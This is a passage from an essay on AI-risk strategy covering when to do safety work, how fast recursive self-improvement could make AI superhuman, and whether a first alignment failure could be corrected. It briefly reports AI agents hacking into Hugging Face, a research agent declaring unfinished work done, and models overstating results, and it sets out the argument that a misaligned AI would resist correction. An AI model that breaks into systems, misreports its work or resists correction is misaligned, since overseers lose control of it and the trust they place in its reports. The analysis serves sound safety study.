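Hatz still defends comparing AI to nuclear weapons, because most uses of the comparison don't require the two technologies to be alike. Strategists can borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from failures such as Baruch's, and take ambitious proposals more seriously because governments once did. These uses are reasonable, but none of them supports an estimate of how likely an AI treaty is to succeed. The early nuclear age is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, and one large shock could have changed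 how it ended.

### Successes and failures that nobody records

AI Impacts wants to know whether successful early action is rare because people seldom try it or because it tends to fail. The historical record can't settle this. When early action prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to write about, and people may decide that the danger was never real. People also forget early action that failed because the danger never appeared. For example, few people would have heard of Szilárd's patent if Hahn had discovered fission a few years later, because the Admiralty would have dropped it.

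Uneven reporting of successes and failures could greatly distort the historical record. If half of all early efforts succeed, but historians notice one in twenty of the successes and one in five of the failures, the recorded success rate would be 20%. If they instead noticed successes four times as often as failures, it would be 80%. AI Impacts found its cases by searching the internet, asking colleagues and offering a bounty for leads, all of which favour famous stories, so its failure to find a clear precedent is weak evidence that early preparation doesn't work.

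### Specific plans and general capacity

Szilárd's most specific plan, the patent, was mostly wrong. He benefited more from working on it, because he learned the physics, made contacts among physicists, and developed a procedure for handling dangerous results that didn't depend on which element would sustain the reaction. Wellerstein considers the institutions of secrecy that grew out of his campaign more important than the patent or the letter to Roosevelt.

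The best story about general capacity is unconfirmed. The economist Lant Pritchett credits India's quick recovery from its 1991 financial crisis to a think tank that the Ford Foundation had set up ten years earlier. In his account, the think tank seemed to achieve nothing for a decade, but most of the key officials in the crisis had learned from it. Sinick could find nobody able to check this. AI Impacts' survey provides little evidence either, because its criteria favour measures that have no other use, so general capacity scores poorly.

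Specific plans can succeed if people know exactly what will fail, as the cryptographers preparing for quantum computers did. For superhuman AI, the case for training experts and building institutions early is stronger than the case for settling the details of a rescue plan, though this comparison rests on a few anecdotes.

One risk of general capacity is that other people can use it for other ends. The physicists who began censoring themselves in 1939 and 1940 expected this to be temporary. By 1943 it had become military secrecy, and much of that secrecy outlasted the war. Szilárd helped to build the first reactor, a step towards the American bomb, and in 1945 petitioned against using the bomb on Japan.

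## Which work to do early and which to leave until later

Besides the anecdotes about physicists, Ord's analysis in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) supports building general capacity before settling on specific plans. Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when somebody does it. He found one effect that favours waiting and four that favour starting early, and these effects apply to different kinds of work.

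### Ord's five effects

The effect that favours waiting is nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the less people know about what form it will take. Ord imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another risk mattered more, that she worked on a minor part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

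Course setting, which means finding a better direction and switching to it, is more valuable when done early. If a movement is training specialists in a single risk when it ought to be training generalists, it wastes more effort every year until somebody notices. Self-improvement is also more valuable the sooner it happens. A student takes a degree at the start of her career so that she has more years to use it, and an organisation that learns early how to raise $1 million a year instead of $10,000 likewise benefits for longer.

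Growth means using labour now to obtain more labour later. Money in the stock market might double in two or three decades, but a movement that recruits people can grow faster until the people most likely to join have done so. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, at 10–25% a year. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. Hundredfold growth takes about 21 years at 25% a year and about 48 years at 10%. Fast growth is also risky because newcomers may change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

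Ord was least certain about the remaining effect, serial depth. The business examples he knew of suggested a head start of at most a couple of years, and he couldn't say how that compared with the danger of working on the wrong problem.

When Ord wrote, the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of 174 experts was 2040, and the median among the leading AI researchers surveyed was 2050. Because that left 25 to 35 years, he advised people to put more of the next decade into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave more of the research on specific risks to the decades after that. Money, influence and trained people keep their value whatever form the danger takes, so it matters little for them that we can't yet foresee the danger clearly. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, or that gives the subject enough academic standing to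 attract many more researchers.

Those exceptions may be larger than Ord allowed. A reader replied the next day that interesting research attracts people who want to do research better than talking about it does, because talk attracts people who like to talk. The reader also thought that working on a concrete problem teaches researchers things that planning can't. If research is one of the best ways to recruit, it makes little sense to spend one decade recruiting and leave the research until the next.

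### Serial and parallel research

Suppose a problem has ten steps, each of which would take one researcher a year, and the answer to each determines the next question. Ten researchers would have to take the steps in order and share the work within each one. If they can divide only half of each step, the problem takes them five and a half years instead of one. Extra researchers can also try several first steps at once, in case one leads to a shorter route.

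In *A note about differential technological development*, Nate Soares argues that alignment needs a lot of serial time. In his toy model, the problem takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that people can do in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four lines of work that each take 25 years, however many people join. If human-level AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer makes success impossible, even if doing so completes all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares directs this argument at researchers who justify speeding up AI by the safety insights they gain along the way.

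Soares thinks that work closely tied to observing today's systems is mostly parallel, since many people can make observations at once, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity, or Alexander Grothendieck's reworking of algebraic geometry, without withdrawing for several years to think. He also believes that fields often advance by generations. Students grow up with a slightly wrong framework, learn enough from it to see the remaining problem, and are young enough to find a new way of looking at it. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however large the field becomes.

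One reader objected that all of these examples come from mathematics and theory, and that engineers work well in parallel, as wartime projects show. The reply was that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to do it even in principle. Another reader thought rough practical know-how about alignment might be enough for AI of about human ability, and that AI could then help with the next stage.

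Soares made up the 25 years, and he has no measurement of how much alignment research is serial. But his argument holds if the serial part takes longer than the time that remains. If five years remain, six years of serial work would be too much, and six years is a plausible guess for a new theory. Theoretical research may therefore be an exception to Ord's advice to leave specific research until later, unless AI researchers can shorten the serial steps.

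### Cotton-Barratt's models

Another reason to do specific research early came up in the comments on Ord's essay. If AI could arrive in either 10 or 50 years, and most safety research will happen after year 20, then research done now will be a much larger share of the total in the 10-year case. Cotton-Barratt (2015) worked out how much this matters in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

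He begins from an assumption about problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to the nearest power of ten, which *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* sets out in detail. Suppose that solving alignment could take anywhere from 100 to a million researcher-years, with each power of ten equally likely. There is then a 25% chance that it takes between 100 and 1,000, and the same chance that it takes between 100,000 and a million. If the range runs from *a* to *b*, the chance that *x* researcher-years will be enough is

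P(success) = ln(*x*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*).

Each doubling of effort adds the same amount to this chance, about 7.5 percentage points in the example. The chance that one additional researcher-year makes the difference is the slope of the curve,

1 / (*x* ln(*b*/*a*)),

which falls as 1/*x*. An extra year is therefore worth ten times as much if the total effort will come to 1,000 years as it is if the total will come to 10,000.

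This assumption suits a question that people have to answer only once, but not a known task that they repeat many times, such as replacing old cryptography, whose cost they can estimate in advance. Writers on alignment still treat its difficulty as uncertain by orders of magnitude. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* uses a roughly logarithmic scale of difficulty, with the effort it took to make steam engines safe as one of the points.

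Cotton-Barratt compares safety work for an early scenario (E), in which roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years, with work for a late one (L), in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. In his direct model, extra work today doesn't change how much other people do later. The value of early-scenario work, as a multiple of the value of late-scenario work, is

*p*(E)/*p*(L) × *n*(E)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(E).

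Here *p* is the probability of the scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will be to it, and *r* is the total resources that people will have put in by the time they need a solution. The ratio of resources is inverted because the value of extra work falls as the total rises.

The growth model makes the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work. If somebody makes a field 1% larger today, it stays 1% larger until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1% is worth the same whatever the eventual total, so *r* drops out. What counts is how much one unit of work adds in proportion to *h*, the work that people have done so far:

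*p*(E)/*p*(L) × *h*(L)/*h*(E).

Researchers at the institute supplied the estimates.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to late | Eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, early to late | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total resources, late to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done so far, late to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the median values, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario is worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66, which makes extra work on the late scenario worth about 1.5 times as much as on the early one.

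The models disagree because they make different assumptions about whether a year of work grows after it is done. In the direct model, it stays one year. If the early scenario will receive 1,000 researcher-years in total and the late one 10,000, that year is 0.1% of the early total and 0.01% of the late one. In the growth model, the year multiplies along with the field, so a long wait doesn't dilute it. The early scenario's only advantage is then its smaller stock of past work. This gives it a threefold advantage, which isn't enough to make up for being less than a quarter as likely as the late scenario.

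Neither result is robust. With the other estimates held at their medians, the direct model favours the early scenario only if the late scenario will receive more than about three times the resources, and one of the five people who estimated that ratio put it at 1.4. The growth model switches to favouring the early scenario once the ratio of past work exceeds 4.5, and two of the five put it above that. When every estimate is set to its most extreme value, the direct model's result ranges from 0.12 to 153 and the growth model's from 0.17 to 17.

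The result also depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic, so that the value of extra work falls as 1/*x*. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes a case in which returns are worse than this, because lines of inquiry differ in promise by many orders of magnitude and researchers can tell which to try first. If the value of extra work fell as 1/*x*², the tenfold difference in resources would make a hundredfold difference in that value, and the direct model would give 33. If it fell only as 1/√*x*, the model would give almost exactly 1.

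Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He concludes that work on one scenario is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. He also leans towards more work on early arrival, partly because people may neglect it for a reason outside the models. They hate looking silly, and someone who spends twenty years preparing for an event with a 1% chance of happening will almost certainly seem afterwards to have wasted that time.

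### The advice in hindsight

Ord's advice was for the decade that ended in 2024. In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who picks out posts for the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers of Ord's essay whether the movement had used that decade well. He also polled them on whether it should have invested more in community growth at the expense of research. Three people explained their votes. One was wary of second-guessing "a pretty marked success" but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand. Another thought the movement might have done well to invest in growth, as the newer School for Moral Ambition has. The third thought that people who expect AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. Three comments are weak evidence, but the research itself provides more.

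Nearsightedness reduced the value of some early alignment research. Much of that research belonged to agent foundations, a branch of mathematics and philosophy about how an ideal reasoner would form beliefs and make decisions. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of human text, look very different from such a reasoner. In a comment on Richard Ngo's 2026 retrospective *What just happened?*, one early contributor calls the field "only" extremely fun and sees little connection between it and the AIs that companies are building now.

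Other researchers had bet on "prosaic AGI", the idea that existing methods would reach human-level AI without any fundamental discovery about intelligence. Ngo, who thinks highly of agent foundations, grants that events have vindicated this as a prediction, but not as a research strategy. When a commenter wrote that technical safety research had become surprisingly good, Ngo found the remark bizarre after so many incidents of AI hacking on its own. He also pointed out that most of the promising work the commenter listed was theoretical and didn't need experiments with language models.

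Concepts from the early theory seem to have lasted better than its theorems. Another commenter credits theoretical safety research, more than machine learning, with the study of deception and of inner misalignment, where a system learns a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Since only a few people worked on agent foundations, its record is weak evidence of what a larger effort would have found.

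Investment in people and institutions held its value better as the technology changed. In his 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field that Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. Language models didn't make their skills obsolete. Ord also mentions Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 and which more than 10,000 people have joined by pledging part of their income to charity. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he feared that AI would arrive first, but he now meets many people who work on the largest risks because they read it. Ord chose these successes and took part in them, and a fair test would also count the organisations that closed. Still, they fit his prediction that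 general resources would remain useful if the technology developed in unexpected ways.

Growth also had a harmful effect that isn't among Ord's five. In a follow-up under the same main title, *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance AI over the last decade, and helped the three leading companies push towards human-level AI in the name of safety. One commenter doubts that anybody made an avoidable mistake, arguing that capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to the importance of human-level AI was bound to make some people race to build it.

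That defence justifies the researchers' conduct better than it justifies the strategy. If spreading the idea inevitably recruits competitors as well as safety researchers, some of the hundred hours that Ord expected from one hour of recruiting will go to work that shortens the time available to everyone else. On Soares's model, even a few of these hours could do more harm than the rest do good. Training people for audits or government carries less of this risk than a general campaign about how powerful AI will become.

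### What changes when timelines are short

An hour of recruiting that compounds at 25% a year becomes about three hours after five years, or 1.6 hours at 10%. That growth is too small to justify postponing research that is ready to start. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to wait now that researchers have capable systems to experiment on. By Ord's reasoning, direct research therefore deserves a much larger share of the effort today. He adds in the essay for Forethought that safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which makes direct work now even more valuable.

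Newer forecasts also change the results of Cotton-Barratt's models. Ord's forecast from March, extended as before, gives about a 60% chance that transformative AI arrives within 20 years and a 24% chance that it arrives in the following 50. This raises the probability ratio from 0.22 to 2.5. With the other medians unchanged, both models now favour the early scenario, by factors of about 37 and 7.

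Twenty years is no longer a useful place to divide the scenarios, though, because few people are choosing between work that becomes useful before 2046 and work that becomes useful after it. If early means within five years, Ord's forecast gives the early scenario a 20% chance and the following 95 years 70%. The ratio is 0.29, close to the 2015 figure, and the models again give conflicting results, 4.3 and 0.86. The other ratios have probably changed too. The early scenario may now have the larger stock of past work, because so much recent safety work deals with current language models. That would shift the growth model's result further towards the late scenario.

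Forethought suggests that which work to do early depends on who is doing it. Its note compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For reducing the risk that AI takes over, it advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately to plan for the 2027 scenario. It advises funders to plan for something closer to 2035, because new projects couldn't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. For improving how the future goes if AI doesn't take over, it advises planning for 2045.

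Part of this advice depends on very speculative numbers. The note's two authors estimate that, if there is no takeover, the future is worth 29% or 54% more when the transition comes in 2035 than when it comes in 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. On those figures, someone should focus on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk there by about 1.3 to 1.5 times as much as in the 2035 one. The authors say they could have ranked the scenarios the other way on a different day. The advice to funders is more reliable, since hiring and training take time whatever the future is worth.

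The first commenter on Ord's 2026 essay argues that work for short timelines transfers well to longer ones, and better than the other way round. A team that learns to test next year's models will still have its skills in 2035, while a programme for high-school students contributes almost nothing by the end of 2027. Forethought partly agrees, but warns that some long-term work can't be put off without loss. One of its examples is a strong AI safety community in China, which would take many years to build and would matter most if AI arrives late, when China is more likely to be in the lead. Anyone who waits for the short scenarios to pass before starting will lose some of the years this work needs.

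## How quickly human-level AI could become superhuman

People who put off slow work may be counting on time to finish it after human-level AI arrives, which is an obvious sign to wait for. How much they could still finish depends on how long human-level AI then takes to become superhuman, a period forecasters call takeoff. Ten years would be long enough to train a new generation of researchers, but one year would not.

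Speed also affects how well people decide. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the hundred years from 1925 compressed into ten. On that timetable, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy answers the Soviet ultimatum within 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a quite different and far riskier course.

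MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years once it can stand in for human researchers. If people sped up too, events would take the same course, only sooner, but people would think and talk no faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest imagining that technology advances at its usual pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

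### Four routes past the human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level to superhuman AI, which developers could follow at the same time. The most predictable is to keep scaling up computing power, models and data. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, companies invest about 2.5 times as many dollars, and better algorithms do the same job with a third of the computing. Multiplying these gives the growth in effective compute:

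1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

or roughly tenfold a year. Ten years of this would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, enough to run more copies of today's AI than there are people for every copy running now. Even if investment stopped growing, the cost of a fixed task would fall about fourfold a year. A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

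The figure for algorithms is the least certain of the three. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from 2.5-fold a year, for the first stage of training at the largest scale, to 10-fold, for the whole process. Effective compute would then grow about 9-fold or 37-fold a year, and after five years the two forecasts would differ by a factor of about a thousand. Ability may also grow more slowly than compute. If every equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress in ability.

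A second route is a new kind of AI. Current models mostly stop learning when their training ends, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, July 2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. A design that kept learning might remove that weakness, but nobody can forecast when someone will invent one.

The third way is to organise many human-level systems into a collective. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large one could be. OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. That is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's. However,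 20 million copies of one mind may not be much cleverer than a few thousand, because copies lack the variety of knowledge that human organisations benefit from.

The fourth route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It could make takeoff much faster than the other three routes would, and there is no historical precedent from which to forecast it.

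Several obstacles could slow these routes. Developers may run out of good human-written text later this decade, though AI can also generate data by practising on problems with checkable answers. Chips and energy may become unaffordable unless AI earns enough to pay for them. Neural networks may be the wrong tool for human-level AI, or poor at forming new concepts because they learn mostly from human ones. Research usually gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Governments might slow development after an accident.

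The remaining obstacle on Genewein and colleagues' list, evaluation, seems the most serious for recursive self-improvement. Nobody knows how to grade general ability beyond the human level, and a system that can't tell an improvement from a mistake may get stuck or get worse. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether any of these obstacles would stop progress or only slow it.

### The arithmetic of recursive self-improvement

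Good wrote in 1965 that once a machine could design better machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty of the research or the number of AI researchers grows faster.

Economists express this with a number, *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when researchers double the total effort they have put into improving it. Efficiency here means how much AI work a given set of chips can do. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. To double efficiency once more, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But after each doubling, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling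 therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last.

If *r* is 1.5, the work needed for each doubling grows 1.59-fold while the workforce doubles, so each doubling takes about a fifth less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 4.8 months and the third 3.8. At that rate, an endless series of doublings would fit into about 2.4 years. If *r* is 0.7, the work grows 2.7-fold each time, which is faster than the workforce grows, so progress slows down.

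The table assumes a first doubling of six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 27 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 1.7 years |

The best available estimates of *r* are based on past progress in three subfields of AI. Chan and colleagues take them from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean a fast takeoff. But the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.07 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1, so the data are compatible with both the top and the bottom of the table.

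Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. They find that after about 17 months AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take five weeks. Their calculation uses an estimate that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. Without that extra gain, the same *r* gives a tenfold pace after about 23 months.

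### What the arithmetic leaves out

AI systems doing research would need chips to test their ideas as well as to think of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If AI produced a thousand times as many ideas on the same chips, most of those ideas would have to wait to be tested.

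*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) shows that the answer depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips caps useful research effort however many AI researchers there are. Better software alone could then cause an explosion only if a fixed number of human researchers could have caused one. If σ is above 1, thinking can make up for missing experiments, and an explosion is at least possible.

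The limited data don't show whether a software-only explosion is possible. According to Chan and colleagues, they rule one out if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Experiments may not have to grow that fast, because researchers can sometimes predict how a large model will behave from very small ones.

The estimates of *r* may be too high for the same reason. They come from years when companies were adding chips rapidly, and some ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help mainly at large scale. Part of the progress attributed to research in these estimates may be due to the added chips.

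People may also still have to do some of the research. If they do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research overall can go at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest.

Generation time also limits how quickly AI can improve. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, defines it as the time one improvement in AI takes to produce the next. The doubling formula treats improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until it exists, and large training runs can take three months or more. With *r* at 1.5, the formula implies that the fifth doubling would take only 2.4 months, which is shorter than such a run. Ord proves that if generation time can't fall below some minimum, AI can't improve without limit in a finite time, no matter how much each generation adds.

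This doesn't rule out a fast takeoff. Ord thinks growth could well speed up while AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster steady rate once the time between AI generations stops falling, and then level off near some limit. That limit might be far above human ability, and software could improve a thousandfold before reaching it.

Other omissions make the arithmetic underestimate how quickly AI could improve. It counts only the gains from AI becoming cheaper to run, so Ord describes it as a model of a labour explosion more than of an intelligence explosion. AI that also became cleverer might do things that no number of mediocre researchers could. The arithmetic also holds the number of chips fixed, although a company with better AI would earn more and buy more chips. That feedback loop is slower because chip factories take years to build.

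### How well AI does AI research now

All of this assumes that AI can do the research, and companies' own figures show it doing more every month. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how chatbots that wrote snippets of code gave way to agents that write and edit whole files. By May, AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code, up from a few percent in January 2025, and each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' decisions about research with those of its researchers. The models released in 2025 did better half the time, and a newer one, Mythos Preview, did better 64% of the time.

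Chan and colleagues report that the share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol by itself carried out the later stages of training a smaller model at OpenAI, working from a fairly vague instruction.

The code figures are the weakest of these, because an eightfold increase in code doesn't imply the same increase in progress. The companies also chose what to measure. AI has done much worse in outside tests of whether it can do a research project from beginning to end.

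In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described one such test, in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training technique. The standard to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best result, from GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their results.

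In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions that human scientists had already worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists rejected both resulting papers. Some of the failures were due to poor judgement. One agent declared its project finished seven hours early, shortly after its own automatic reviewer had rejected the work again, R&D World reports. When the team tried GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours it could not use.

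Before the experiment, two-thirds of the co-authors the team surveyed thought the software around the model might explain a failure. The team therefore repeated one experiment with different software and a stronger setting of the model, and saw nearly all the same mistakes.

One invention and two research questions are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. But the results fit a pattern in which AI does very well when a program can score each attempt, and much less well when it has to decide which question matters or when to give up on an idea. Much of AI research can be scored this way, for example by how fast a program runs, so the feedback could become strong there first.

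Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate whether the feedback is already self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without any more staff or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and find that for that to happen, each extra point would have to make AI research 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. If Anthropic's engineers became four times as productive over that period, as their survey answers imply, each point raised productivity by about 9%.

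That is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. But the gain per point has been rising, and the threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that the return to research, which is close to *r*, is 1. With the average of the estimates above, about 1.4, the threshold would fall to 11%. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is newer than this calculation, but a company can speed up for a while without the acceleration sustaining itself. Two of the paper's co-authors conclude in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

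Specialists also disagree about how quickly human-level AI could become superhuman. In interviews in August and September 2025, 20 of 25 leading researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about when it would come. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

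### Why takeoff might be slow

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the best-known case against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that its defenders rely on unsupported assumptions about growth. To get from human level to far beyond it, AI would have to keep improving at an accelerating rate for a long time, and few processes do that. Good ideas become harder to find, and one slow component can hold up all the others. Exponential growth in computing power has also often produced only steady improvement in performance, for example at chess.

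The chess example is weaker than it looks because, as Ord explains, chess ratings are logarithmic. A program whose rating rises steadily multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year, so whether its progress counts as steady or exponential depends on the scale. But Thorstad's main point still holds. Genewein and colleagues also call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, and the wide ranges for *r* give no reason to be confident in it.

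The case for early preparation holds even if the acceleration doesn't last. Suppose *r* is 1.5 until software is 32 times as efficient, and improvement then stops. Those five doublings would take 20 months. Nobody knows whether that gain would be enough to make human-level AI superhuman, but 20 months would leave very little time for anyone who had put off preparing.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even if laboratories make rapid progress, its effects will spread through society slowly, as those of electricity did. Factories had access to electric power for decades before it raised their productivity much, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. On this view, people could still have time to adapt even if AI matters as much as the internet.

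So far the economy looks much as they would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, which could slow the AI laboratories.

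However, AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it, without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in easily checked work such as programming and mathematics while the wider economy barely changed. Narayanan and Kapoor could then be right about slow adoption in offices and hospitals even if AI became superhuman inside a laboratory.

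Slow adoption would give people longer to adjust to changes in their jobs. It would do less to postpone the danger from a badly aligned system, which can do harm before it is widely used. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still in testing. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that intelligence isn't the same as power and that people can limit what AI has access to, which is a good reason to build such limits early.

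Another drawback of waiting for human-level AI is that outsiders may not see it arrive. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that AI research will become automated gradually, with no single recognisable event, and almost entirely out of public view. Of the 25 researchers interviewed in 2025, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their best research systems to themselves. If takeoff lasts two years and the public learns of it after one, governments would have only one year left to respond.

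Chan and colleagues propose requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms are improving. Ord would also have them report the generation time. Chan and colleagues also want governments to prepare emergency measures now and activate them as evidence comes in. A reporting law takes a year or two, and a takeoff could begin in 2027, so legislators who want the figures before it starts have little time left to pass one.

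## Whether a first failure could be corrected

A fast takeoff would be less alarming if people could correct its failures afterward, as they eventually made cars safer after accidents. But people can correct a failure only if they survive it and still have the power to change the design, and a failure of superhuman AI might leave nobody able to do that.

### The single-attempt argument

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case that a first failure could be final. It has four steps:

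1. Developers can safely test an alignment method only on AI that is too weak to take over the world.
2. Sooner or later, the method has to work on AI that is strong enough to do so.
3. The strong AI will differ from the weak AI in many ways, and some of these differences may make the method fail.
4. If the method fails, the AI will stop people from correcting it, and nobody will be able to repair the mistake.

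The method therefore has to work the first time it really matters, under conditions in which nobody has tested it.

Yudkowsky compares developing superhuman AI to raising a dragon in a city. The keepers can learn a lot while it is small, but what they learn must still hold on the day it becomes able to defeat the army and burn the city down. If the dragon takes ten years to grow up instead of one night, they have more time to study it, but it will still become able to destroy the city.

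Early experiments can still be useful. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has often debated Yudkowsky, agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn something about it beforehand. The dispute is about how much of what they learn will carry over to that try.

Yudkowsky has illustrated the difficulty with invented numbers. Suppose two dozen things change between the weak systems and the strong one. Developers see early signs of twelve of them and foresee another six by thinking hard, which leaves six surprises. Yudkowsky's example doesn't say how dangerous each surprise is, but the result depends heavily on it. If each has an independent 20% chance of defeating the safety method, the method survives all six with probability

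0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26.

If each has a 2% chance, the method survives with a probability of about 0.89.

The leaders of MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene. AI researchers in general seem less pessimistic. In a survey of more than 2,500 of them, cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, just over half gave at least a 10% chance that people's inability to control future AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Even a 10% chance is large when deciding whether to prepare.

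### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on a sharp difference between AI that can't take over and AI that can. Buck Shlegeris, of the safety group Redwood Research, objects that new conditions alone don't make a method likely to fail, since a machine that works in America usually works in Australia too. Anyone who predicts failure should say which difference will cause it. Car makers can rely on crash tests because the cars they sell are nearly identical to the ones they wreck. Satellite engineers have a harder job because they can test every part in a vacuum chamber but can't remove the effect of gravity.

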